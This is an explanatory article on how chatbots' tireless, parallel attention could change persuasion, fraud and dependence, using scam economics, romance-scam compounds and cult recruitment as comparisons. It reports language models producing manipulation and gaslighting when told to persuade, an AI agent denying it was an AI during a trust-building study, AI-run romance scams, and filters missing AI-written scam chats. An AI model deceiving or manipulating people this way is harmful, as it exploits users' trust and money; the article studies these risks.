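# Unlimited attention from AI chatbots as a means of persuasion

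## What unbounded attention means

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. Unbounded attention is a chatbot's ability to attend to a person without the human limits of time, effort and fatigue. This ability matters both to research on chatbots as persuaders and to research on them as companions. "Attention" here describes the program's behaviour, which is to reply and keep replying, and does not imply that the program takes an interest in anyone.

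For their paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) hired 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, at £140 an hour, to ask strangers by text chat for a donation to Save the Children. The canvassers held about a thousand conversations, some 57 each. The researchers gave the same job to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, which held about 1,500. At roughly ten minutes each, those would take one canvasser 250 hours, or six working weeks. To speak to more people, a canvasser has to work longer or bring in a colleague, while whoever runs the model only has to pay for more computing.

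### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and dependence

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether the arguments are good or bad. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses a person's own judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. The philosopher Joel Rudinow defined it similarly in 1978, as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. No definition is generally accepted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises difficulties for every main candidate, including the idea of bypassing. For example, a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing and leaves the parent able to think, yet people commonly count nagging as manipulation. "Bypass" therefore has to mean something like getting round a person's judgement without disabling it.

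Nagging also matters here because it takes the nagger time. When it succeeds, it does so by outlasting the other person. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that a target whose resistance has worn down may form intentions at odds with their own considered values (though the laboratory effect he drew on, "ego depletion", has done badly in large replications). But persistence alone is not necessarily manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear that they are unwelcome, and judges this excessive but probably not manipulative. The same judgment would apply to a tireless chatbot that sticks to honest reasons.

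Coercion changes a person's options. A robber with a knife makes refusal too dangerous but leaves the victim's reasoning intact. Manipulation leaves the options alone and, as the philosopher Joseph Raz put it, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A chatbot usually has little power to coerce users, since they can close the window. This separates it from an abuser who practises coercive control, which means dominating another person through sustained isolation, monitoring, intimidation and regulation of daily life.

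Emotional dependence on a chatbot is feeling that one needs it and being distressed when separated from it. Because it is a condition rather than an act, it can arise when nobody has tried to change anyone's mind. It differs from coercion because nobody imposes a penalty for leaving; the pain of leaving comes from the attachment. It can still make a person easier to manipulate. One familiar tactic is to threaten to end a friendship unless the other person gives in, which only works on someone who would miss the friend.

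### The five components

Unbounded attention has five components, and a system can have any of them without the others.

Parallelism is the number of people one persuader can talk to at the same time. A canvasser on the street has a parallelism of one, or perhaps three if a family stops. A bulk email reaches millions of people at once, but only as a one-way message.

Availability is when and for how long people can reach a persuader. Dots, personal assistants that OpenAI launched in September 2026, are a current example. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, says that users can contact their assistant at any time through ChatGPT, text message or workplace chat, or talk to it in a voice call. A telephone helpline that volunteers staff in shifts keeps the same hours but has almost no parallelism, because each volunteer takes one caller at a time. Someone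 who calls back at four in the morning also gets a volunteer they don't know.

Patience is the willingness to continue through repetition, hostility or slow progress without tiring. A program is patient only in the sense that it does continue, answering the same question as readily the fortieth time as the first. A designer can remove a chatbot's patience without reducing its availability, for instance by programming it to end any conversation in which the user becomes abusive.

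Throughput is how much a persuader can say per minute of conversation. In an earlier experiment in the same series, Hackenburg and colleagues set champion debaters against AI models in text chats about British policy. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The models averaged 294 words and began to answer in under a second. Most adults need more than a minute to read 294 words, so the pace of a conversation with a model depends mainly on how fast the person reads.

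Attentiveness is how closely replies address what the person has said, in this conversation and earlier ones. A good therapist is very attentive for one hour a week. OpenAI advertises a version of this attentiveness for Dots, which are supposed to learn more about a user's preferences and ways of thinking the longer they work together.

Experimenters can remove one of these components without the others and observe the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted throughput by limiting one group of AI persuaders to replies of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. The slowed models could still talk to any number of people, at any hour, without tiring.

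### Books, broadcasts, feeds and ELIZA

Books and television already offered constant availability. Comparing all five components makes it clearer what a chatbot adds.

| | Parallelism | Availability | Patience | Throughput | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | One person or a few | Some hours of the week | Runs out | Speaking or typing speed | High, while it lasts |
| Book | Every reader | Constant | Nothing to exhaust | The reader's own pace | None |
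| Broadcast | The whole audience | Constant | Nothing to exhaust | Speaking speed | None |
| Recommendation feed | Every user | Constant | Nothing to exhaust | As fast as the user scrolls | Selects items, writes no reply |
| Chatbot | As many as computing allows | Constant, within usage caps | Practically unlimited | Up to the user's reading speed | Replies to the individual, with imperfect memory |

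Among older media, the recommendation feed, the stream of posts or videos that an app such as TikTok picks for each user, comes closest to a chatbot. It adapts to each user by tracking what they linger on, but it picks from items that somebody made for an audience. A viewer who thinks "that would never work for me, because of my job" gets another video, perhaps a better-chosen one. A canvasser or a chatbot can ask about the job. The difference is almost entirely in attentiveness, so any new danger from chatbots must come from attentiveness itself or from its combination with the four components that older media already had in some form.

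An early chatbot, ELIZA, suggested that people might confide in a program that merely replies to them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published it in 1966. It picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned the person's statements back into questions, in the manner of a psychotherapist, without understanding them. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could continue in private. This is a single anecdote, not experimental evidence.

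### What remains limited

"Unbounded" means free of the human limits, but other limits remain because computing costs money. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reports asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why Dots were at first open only to Pro subscribers. He answered that the feature needs a lot of computing and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use it. About nine weeks later, on 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus plan, which costs $20 a month according to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. The company credited gains in efficiency. So cost limited access to this kind of attention for about two months. Companies also cap how much a subscriber can use a model in a given period, and a user who reaches the cap mid-conversation has to wait or pay.

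A chatbot's memory is also limited. A language model works from a limited amount of text, so something a user said in March affects a reply in June only if the product stored it and retrieves it at the right moment. Human friends also forget things, but they rarely forget that they have met someone.

Unlike a canvasser, who can stop a stranger in the street, many chatbots speak only when spoken to, so their influence depends on the person opening the app. In autumn 2026 several products moved away from waiting for the user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents an assistant that "proactively helps people" and suggests ideas, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises help "before you ask". Ortiz, a self-described sceptic about such agents, set up Dots on her phone and began to receive notifications without typing anything further. In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026),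 the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler credits the startup Instinct with starting the trend by messaging users from the outset. He also names GrokBot, Copilot and Anthropic's Duet as competitors, but describes unprompted nudges only from Instinct, Muse and Dots.

These messages mostly concern errands. OpenAI's examples include an internet bill that has gone up and a television that has become cheaper since the user bought it. The user has to set the assistant up and can turn it off, so it is much less intrusive than a stranger who will not leave. But a chatbot that can start a conversation about a bill can also bring up any other subject. People used to be reassured that chatbots only answer, but that is no longer true of every mainstream product.

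### Three sources of influence

A swindler, recruiter or propagandist may use a chatbot to do the time-consuming work of persuading a target. A fraud that unfolds over weeks needs somebody to write the messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues count scams and coercive personalised influence campaigns among the activities that a shortage of human workers has historically held back.

A company may also profit when users spend another hour on the app or pay for another month, even if nobody there wants them to believe anything in particular. Emotional dependence is the more obvious risk in this case, since it keeps people coming back whether or not it changes their opinions.

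Finally, a model may influence people in ways that nobody intended. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three language models from 2024 write dialogues in which a chatbot steers a person towards some choice, such as a premium upgrade or a vote in a referendum. Human annotators found manipulation in 84% of the dialogues where the instructions named a manipulative tactic, 75% where the instructions asked for persuasion without naming a tactic, and 10% where the chatbot had only to be helpful. When no tactic was named in the request for persuasion, the most common one was gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). The evidence is indirect, because the models wrote both sides of each dialogue and no real person was manipulated. The seven annotators also agreed much less about gaslighting than about manipulation in general. The persuasion itself was requested,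 but a business that tells its sales chatbot to be persuasive could still get manipulation it did not ask for.

Whether unintended influence counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Many philosophers think manipulation must be intentional, and on their view a model that flatters users because flattery scored well in training does not manipulate them. Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the target any reasons. His account fits the flattering model better, provided the negligence is attributed to the people who trained or deployed it.

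The three cases differ in who gets the attention. A swindler gives it to people who seem likely to hand over money. A company gives it to anyone who brings in more revenue than they cost to serve. When the influence is unintended, anyone talking to the model gets it.

### The argument in six premises

The case for thinking that all this changes persuasion and dependence rests on six premises.

1. Human manipulators must ration their attention, because an hour spent on one person is an hour lost to the others.
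2. Rationing spares most people, since manipulators pass over those who would take too long.
3. A conversational AI need not ration.
4. More attention brings more influence, or more dependence.
5. People accept the attention that a chatbot offers them.
6. Nothing else already supplies that attention.

If all six premises hold, chatbots will bring sustained influence or dependence to many people whom human manipulators would have left alone. The third premise is the safest, though it depends somewhat on the price of computing. The second does not follow from the first, because a manipulator with little time might still send nearly everyone a brief opening message and then focus on those who answer. Love bombing, in which a group surrounds a newcomer with affection and company to draw them in, is a historical example of concentrated attention. Historical examples of people whom nobody had time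 to approach are less clear.

The fourth premise could well be false for some lengths of conversation. A listener may be as convinced after one hour as after ten, or may become more resistant. The premise also combines two claims that need separate evidence, because a person can grow dependent on a chatbot without adopting any of its opinions.

One objection to the fifth premise is that the listener's attention was always the scarce resource, rather than the persuader's time. Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of this. They write that limited attention has long restrained lasting, large-scale changes of opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove that restraint. Their own participants were paid survey-takers, whose policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and such conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Siegler makes a commercial version of the point, warning that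 an assistant that nudges too often, or seems to know too much, will annoy people into switching it off. The objection is weaker for companion chatbots, whose users come looking for company. The sixth premise matters more for these users, since a person with attentive friends has less to gain from a machine that is always available than a person with none.

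## What attention costs a human swindler

Most strangers a swindler writes to will never pay, so the hours spent on them earn nothing. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, modelled what this means for a swindler who wants to make a profit. With his model, we can put numbers on the first two premises, namely how strictly a swindler has to ration attention and how many people the rationing spares. Herley treats choosing victims as a classification problem, much like screening for a disease, where a looser test catches more sick people but also wrongly flags more healthy ones.

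### Whom to pursue

Herley calls a person "viable" if pursuing them would be profitable. Let d be the share of viable people in the population, G the swindler's net gain from one of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who turns out not to be viable. The swindler cannot tell who is viable, so they combine clues, such as a person's job or address, into a score and pursue everyone who scores above a cut-off they choose.

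Lowering the cut-off raises two numbers together. The true-positive rate is the share of viable people whom the swindler pursues. The false-positive rate is the share of everyone else whom the swindler pursues. In a population of N people, the expected profit is

N × [d × G × (true-positive rate) − (1 − d) × C × (false-positive rate)].

A swindler who works down the list from the highest score meets good prospects first. Further down, each additional viable person comes with more and more hopeless ones. Profit peaks where the next step down would add exactly as much wasted effort as gain. At that point the true-positive rate is rising

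(1 − d)/d × C/G

times as fast as the false-positive rate. Herley calls this ratio the slope. A high slope means that the swindler stops near the top of the list, among the near-certainties. Costly conversations raise the slope, and so does a shortage of viable people.

Pursuing everybody is profitable only if d, the share of people who are viable, is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the gain from each viable person and C is the cost of a failure. If one person in a hundred is viable, G has to be more than 99 times C. Below that threshold, the swindler has to pass over some viable people, and often nearly all of them. In Herley's example, 2,000 people out of 200 million are viable, and each would bring in 100 times the cost of an attempt. The swindler makes the most profit by pursuing only 80 of the 2,000. The other 1,920 would have paid, but pursuing them would mean also pursuing so many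 hopeless prospects that the profit would disappear.

### An example with invented numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one person in 10,000 is viable and that each viable person brings in $2,000. The swindler's true-positive rate is the square root of the false-positive rate, so reaching half of the viable people means pursuing a quarter of everyone else. This swindler is a fairly poor judge of people and, given one viable person and one other, would pick the viable one two times in three. The table gives the best strategy in a population of 10 million, which contains 1,000 viable people.

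| Cost of pursuing one wrong person | Slope at the best cut-off | Viable people reached | Other people pursued | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100 | 5 (0.5%) | About 250 | $5,000 |
| $2 | 10 | 50 (5%) | About 25,000 | $50,000 |
| $0.20 | 1 | 500 (50%) | About 2.5 million (25%) | $500,000 |

When the cost of a conversation falls from $20 to 20 cents, the number of victims rises a hundredfold, but the number of other people pursued rises ten-thousandfold. About one conversation in 5,000 then ends in a payment, compared with about one in 50 before. The swindler becomes much less choosy and spends more in total on failed conversations, $500,000 instead of $5,000. At ten cents, it would be profitable to pursue everybody.

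Swindlers who judge people well gain less from cheap conversation, because they were already finding more of their victims. In Herley's main illustration, the swindler would pick the viable person out of a pair nine times in ten. That swindler reaches about 5% of viable people at a slope of 100, 34% at a slope of 11 and 82% at a slope of 1, so the same hundredfold fall in cost multiplies the victims by about 16.

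Small operators have another reason to be choosy. Herley describes an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. That attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim, even if the strategy would have been profitable in the long run. At 20 cents an attempt, the same $10,000 would pay for 50,000 conversations, which would yield 50 victims on average. Cheaper conversation would therefore make fraud feasible for swindlers who previously could not have afforded a long run of failures.

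### People who were not worth the effort

Pursuing a single person is profitable on average when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the chance of failure times the cost. Suppose someone could lose $200 and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of handing it over. A swindler can expect about $2 from them on average, so they are worth pursuing if a conversation costs 20 cents but not if it costs $20. The same is true of someone with $20,000 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of handing it over. The wages needed for a human conversation protected both people, though neither could have known it, and the lower cost makes them targets even though they are no more gullible than before.

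Herley's model also fixes in advance who is viable. In practice, viability depends partly on the swindler's effort, since a person who would give in after four months of daily messages is not viable to an operator who needs a result within a week. Cheap attention could therefore lower the cut-off and, if the extra months persuade anyone, also make more people viable.

A drop in the share of viable people can cancel out cheaper conversation, because the slope depends on d as much as on C. People who hear from a new false suitor every week may stop answering strangers, and competing swindlers may empty the same victims' accounts. But in the example above, the share of viable people would have to fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million to make up for a hundredfold fall in cost.

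### Why the emails mention Nigeria

The model also offers an answer to the question in Herley's title, why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria. In an online catalogue of scam emails that promise a share of a fortune, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. By then the story was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed the country's name. Since the scammers invented the rest of the story, they could presumably have named a less suspicious country, such as Switzerland.

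Herley argues that sending the first email takes almost no effort, while every reply starts a long and laborious correspondence. The swindler therefore wants only a few replies, from people who will end up paying. An absurd story puts off anyone who might become suspicious halfway through. A more plausible one would attract more people who would pay, but also many more who would waste the swindler's time. Herley inferred this from the model and did not ask any swindlers, so it is a hypothesis about their motives. If it is right, swindlers who can answer replies with little effort have less reason to put people off, and their opening messages should become more believable.

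In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley distinguishes attacks by how their costs grow. Sending a spam email to twice as many people costs very little extra, but having to persuade twice as many people in conversation costs twice as much. The Nigerian scam starts as the first kind of attack and becomes the second once somebody replies. He calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". A chatbot reduces the cost of conversation but doesn't eliminate it, since every conversation still uses some computing.

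Lower conversation costs also weaken a defence that Herley recommends. Volunteers known as scam-baiters pretend to be promising victims to waste swindlers' time. In the model, such decoys can greatly reduce the number of real victims because they make viable targets harder to find. If conversation costs a swindler a hundredth as much, each decoy does a hundredth of the damage, although defenders could also run chatbots as decoys.

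### How scam compounds divide the work

In a romance-baiting fraud, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run much of it from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers have been trafficked. Americans lose an estimated $10 billion a year to scam operations in the region, according to Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026).

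For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. They included 115 low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, while the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. Their accounts closely match Herley's model. Workers send "wrong number" texts or approach people through dating profiles. In the first few conversations, they must find out the person's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investing experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. It drops people who have little money, seldom reply, keep expressing doubts or fail to warm to the worker. The rest receive frequent personal messages for weeks or months. Once a victim trusts the worker, the worker must hand the conversation to senior staff, who get the money.

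Compounds therefore contact almost anyone, but ration their attention after the first message by choosing whom to keep talking to. They make this choice repeatedly, whereas Herley's swindler decides once. A worker who drops a hopeless prospect on the second day has spent only a few messages on them. Workers lose much more time on people who chat happily for six weeks and then refuse to invest.

Most of the labour goes into these conversations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, while the other 13% extracted the money or worked in management, laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues use the 87% to describe the industry, but it comes from this single division, which they mapped from insiders' accounts and staffing data. Even so, it shows why automation would be attractive, since about 260 people there were paid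 or forced to give strangers their attention. Unlike a religious movement, which can draw on its members' free evenings, a compound has to guard, feed and supervise everyone who does the talking.

Workers in scam compounds already talk to far more people at once than a street canvasser could. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, told the Associated Press that he chatted with more than 100 people at a time while posing as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) reports that his instructions allowed four days for each victim and that supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in a month, or about 1,700 a day, so most of them can have received little more than a greeting. He used software built with American AI models, so it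 is hard to say how much of the chatting he did himself.

### Whether AI is now cheaper than trafficked workers

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI. All 34 interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT daily, routinely to polish and translate messages and draft replies. A few operations were testing a set-up in which one worker uses AI to answer several victims at once. None of the insiders described a compound that had fully automated the trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Compounds keep this labour cheap by holding workers in debt and charging them inflated prices for their keep, which on one insider's bill included a charge for "breathing seaside air".

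That comparison is now probably out of date. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, December 2026) priced romance scams run by AI agents in a synthetic online environment. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download, cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour in scam centres. Very small models could not run the scam on their own, and the leading models' safety features held up. In the invented example above, a 90% cut moves the swindler from the first row of the table to the second, from 5 victims to 50. But a synthetic environment cannot show how many real people would pay, and a cheap agent that persuades few of them could still be a bad investment.

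The leading models' safeguards may matter less than this result suggests, since a syndicate can switch to an open model. Safeguards can also miss this kind of fraud. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 AI-written romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. The early weeks of the fraud consist of friendly messages, which contain nothing for a filter to flag.

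The syndicates are still investing in buildings and workers. ABC News reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025. This expansion would be odd if AI could already do the whole job for a tenth of the price, though some of the building may reflect older plans. Police raids in Cambodia are also changing the price of coerced labour. They have emptied many compounds, and NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026) describes thousands of stranded foreign workers on the streets of Phnom Penh. Raids make it riskier to keep a large workforce in one place, which makes software more attractive, but they also leave many desperate people whom a new compound could recruit.

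### Automated romance scams in practice

In 2026 AI companies described operations in which chatbots did part of the talking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that very likely originated in Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media ads for a dating service led them to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. They then moved to the messaging app Telegram, where they received both human and automated replies. Finally a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI estimates that the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its evidence is mainly what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims.

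A larger case came to light in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists a network of fake dating apps among the operations the company disrupted. According to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), a studio in China ran more than 20 versions of the app for users in the United States. Three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with about 25,000 people. Software seems to have taken over much of the work that occupies most of a compound's staff, leaving people to do what it could not yet do convincingly.

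It is harder to tell how common this is. Graphika, a company that investigates deceptive networks online, found little generative AI in romance scams for its 2025 report and has seen increasing use since. The insiders' accounts of daily ChatGPT use in 2024 and 2025 do not necessarily contradict Graphika's finding, because an outside observer cannot easily tell when a scammer had help with a text message. American losses to romance scams rose by 38% in a year, according to KSL, but the total covers scams with and without AI.

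Both operations had to find their targets before any chatbot could talk to them. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people engaged with the Indonesian scam, and that how a scam is distributed matters a good deal, however much AI it uses.

The final stage of the fraud may also stay expensive. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with this stage, which is short but can waste weeks of work if it goes wrong. Gressel and colleagues expect it to remain a human job even as the earlier stages are automated. If so, a compound could win the trust of more victims than its senior staff can handle, and would again have to ration their time, probably in favour of the richest victims. People with small savings would keep some of their old protection until AI could take over the last stage too.

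### A week with one human and one AI partner

A chatbot's attention is useful to a swindler only if it wins people's trust. Gressel and colleagues tested this with volunteers from a university community and its networks, who signed up for a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. Both partners followed the same general plan for building trust in a friendly, platonic way. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers revealed it at the end.

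Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI more than the human partners on the overall score (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest in emotional trust. On two of the component scales, one for reliability and one for trust online, the AI's lead was too small to rule out chance. The AI persuaded 46% of them to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

The participants also sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. One said it made them feel heard, and another called its company "almost addictive". The AI wrote short messages at roughly human speed, so the speed at which it produced text is unlikely to explain its lead. Hackenburg and colleagues tested that factor separately by slowing their models down. The AI's attentiveness, patience and readiness to restart a conversation after a silence could each have contributed, but the trial's results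 don't show which of them did.

About ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the app the AI recommended, and about four (18%) installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but an exact test for paired answers would find it significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. Some participants may also have found the AI's app, a productivity tool, more useful than the puzzle game the human partners recommended.

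The human partners were a weak comparison. They came from a university, had six hours of training and took part as a work duty. Compound workers have months of practice and face punishment if they miss their quotas, and the researchers accept that real scammers would probably do better. The trial is reasonable evidence that an AI can outdo a briefly trained amateur at this work, but it does not establish that an AI can outdo a professional. At a tenth of the price, an AI would not need to outdo a professional to be worth using.

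The trial required participants to take part for 15 minutes a day, so it skipped the stage at which most real targets drop out, when they decide whether to reply. It therefore provides evidence about what attention does once people accept it, but little about whether they would accept it from a stranger. The request also took almost no effort to grant. A person who installs an app to please a new friend may still refuse to send that friend $5,000, so the 46% does not estimate how many people would lose money.

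When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attributed this mainly to hindsight. But some participants had doubts during the week, and one asked the partner about using AI and accepted the denial. With their savings at stake, people might pursue such doubts further or explain them away, as many victims of human swindlers do.

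## Intensive attention in cult recruitment

Scam compounds have to pay or force people to talk to strangers, but a religious movement can ask its members to do it for free, as the Unification Church did extensively in the 1960s and 1970s. Sun Myung Moon, whose followers regarded him as the Messiah, founded the church in Seoul in 1954, and missionaries brought it to the United States in the late 1950s. Newspapers called its members "Moonies" and the church a cult, a loose and usually hostile word for a small religious group with unusual beliefs and heavy demands. Several researchers watched the church recruit, and some counted how many of its guests stayed, so there is unusually good evidence about what the church gained from the hours its members spent on recruitment.

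### Seven conditions for conversion

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, described the church's first American converts, hiding its name and theirs behind pseudonyms. The two sociologists drew on observation of the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, by which time it had 21 converts. They also interviewed converts' families and workmates, and people who had shown some interest but never joined. They concluded that someone converted only if seven conditions held:

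1. The person had felt acute tension for a long time, for example over a bad marriage or a thwarted ambition.
2. They tended to look for religious solutions to their problems, rather than psychiatric or political ones.
3. They had come to see themselves as religious seekers, usually after trying several churches.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as a move to a new town or a failed exam.
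5. They formed an emotional bond with at least one member, or already had one.
6. They had no close ties outside the group, or those ties did not hold them back.
7. They had intensive interaction with members.

The first six conditions were enough to make people say they believed. Only intensive interaction turned them into "total converts", who gave the group their time and money as well. Lofland and Stark defined intensive interaction as "concrete, daily, and even hourly accessibility" to members, which in practice meant living very close to them.

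The last three conditions all concern attention. Intensive interaction gives the person a lot of attention, which can create a bond with a member. Weak outside ties mean that the person gets no attention from others that would draw them away from the group.

The church's first missionary in America, whom the study calls Miss Lee, persuaded five people near a university town in the Pacific Northwest to say they believed. For many months they did little more. Then she moved into the house of a married couple among them, a few dozen yards from two of the others, and daily contact drew all five in until they gave the group everything they had. The whole process took two years. A later recruit already half believed, but members needed 11 months of hints and pressure to get her to move from her apartment into their communal house, and she was completely dedicated two months after that.

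Outside ties could defeat this effort. One newly married student grew close to Miss Lee and another member, but his wife was uncomfortable at the group's gatherings. One night he tearfully announced that he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. He stopped believing it only months later, after the friendships had ended. This fits Lofland and Stark's description of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

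All 15 converts on whom they had full information fitted the model, but they had built the model from the same small group, so the fit was not an independent test. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion*, came closer to an independent test by comparing case studies of ten groups, from Hare Krishna to a UFO cult. They put little trust in the conditions about tension and turning points, because converts often retell their earlier lives as a misery from which the group rescued them. Intensive interaction seemed important in all ten groups, bonds with members in eight and weak outside ties in six.

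Greil and Rudy were generous in counting interaction as present in all ten studies. The Mormon study had no evidence on it, and the UFO cult did not encourage its members to mix much, so they counted the heavy commitment the cult demanded instead. Weak ties to outsiders mattered mostly in groups that the public looked down on and that required members to break with their old lives.

### From the street to the farm

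Lofland thought the church's recruiting in the early 1960s was weak and haphazard. In 1977, he described a Californian operation that had turned recruiting into a five-step routine: picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing.

Members picked up young people in public places and invited them to dinner, often without naming the church. The "hooking" took place at dinner, where a member stayed with the guest, asked about their interests and praised them. The evening led to an invitation to a weekend in the country. There the church "encapsulated" its guests by filling their waking hours with lectures, songs and games and keeping other influences out. One recruit, whose story appeared in The New York Review of Books, was never alone at the church's farm, even in the bathroom. He was uneasy at first about how often his hosts mentioned God, but the feeling wore off over three days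 of songs and games.

The fourth step, loving, is now known as love bombing. Guests came to want more of the affection and praise they received. The next step, committing, was gradual. Members invited guests to stay another week, then longer, and to take on some of the church's work.

Other groups began recruitment in much the same way. Christianity Today's *The Four Steps to Cultic Conversion* found common elements in five movements, including Hare Krishna and the People's Temple. Its account starts with a newcomer who quickly becomes the centre of loving attention.

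Some of these practices were more clearly manipulative than others. Members told the psychiatrist Mark Galanter, who studied the church in the 1970s, that deception had brought in about half of the recruits in its peak years. Hiding the church's name to get someone to a remote farm is manipulation by almost any definition. Affection is harder to classify, especially when the people giving it believe they are saving the guest's soul.

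*Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes how the affection felt. Galanti, an anthropologist, spent a weekend at the church's Camp K in Northern California, posing as a schoolteacher who knew little about the movement. By then the recruiters named the church as soon as she walked in. The lectures bored her. She had expected hunger and exhaustion, but she got three meals and about two snacks a day and stayed in bed until 8:30 or 9:00.

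When a member called Galanti one of the most open people she had ever met, Galanti recognised the compliment as love bombing and enjoyed it anyway. At least a dozen people praised a dance she had made up in about five minutes and knew was silly. Some techniques were too obvious to work on her, such as her host's insistence that the two of them were very alike. But after two and a half days, Galanti was fond of two of the women and felt guilty about deceiving them. She told the friend who picked her up that she had had a great time, and asked to be reminded what was so bad about the Moonies.

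Her religious beliefs had not changed. She thought they might have if she had stayed, because the friendships would have kept her there long enough for her to adopt the group's view of the world. That is conjecture, and one visitor's weekend cannot show how often it happens. Her visit does show that a person can recognise the technique, reject the doctrine and still leave with a warmer view of the people behind it.

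### How many guests stayed

Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, looks back on research she began in the 1970s, when British parents feared that the Unification Church could capture almost anyone. Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tracked more than a thousand people who signed up for the church's residential workshops around London in 1979. Some 90% resisted the pressure to join. Her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) reported that 8% joined for more than a week and that fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Most of those who left did so voluntarily. Galanter followed 104 workshop guests in the United States at about the same time, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar.

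These guests had already agreed to spend a night or more with a religious group, so they were more receptive than the average passer-by. In a survey published in 1985, 54% of 1,000 high-school students around San Francisco recalled contact with someone they took to be a cult recruiter. Like the scam compounds, these groups seem to have approached many people and given most of their time to a few.

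As an illustration, if each of 1,000 guests at the London workshops had one member beside them for two days, the church used 2,000 days of members' time, or at least 50 days for each person who was still a member two years later. Time on the street and in the longer workshops would add to that. Even so, the effort would have been worthwhile for the church, since a committed member might work for it for years without pay.

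But 2,000 days is only five or six people's time for a year, and the British church had a little over 200 members. It could have looked after many more guests than it did, even with three members to each. It apparently lacked people willing to come, and members spent long hours on the street looking for them. On these figures, the objection that the listener's attention is the scarce resource fits cult recruitment well. A workshop companion that took up no member's time would have saved the church some labour but brought in no more guests.

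Members' time did matter in the longer run. *The Unificationist Conversion Narrative* (Pokorny, 2016) analyses 67 conversion stories from the Austrian branch, which was one of the most active in Europe in the early 1970s. Forty of the stories date from 1973 to 1976, and none from after 1994. Pokorny attributes the decline to a loss of available members, as many of the most energetic moved abroad and the rest had families to raise. This is only part of the explanation, because the little street recruiting that continues wins hardly any converts, and the members' children have mostly not wanted to take it up.

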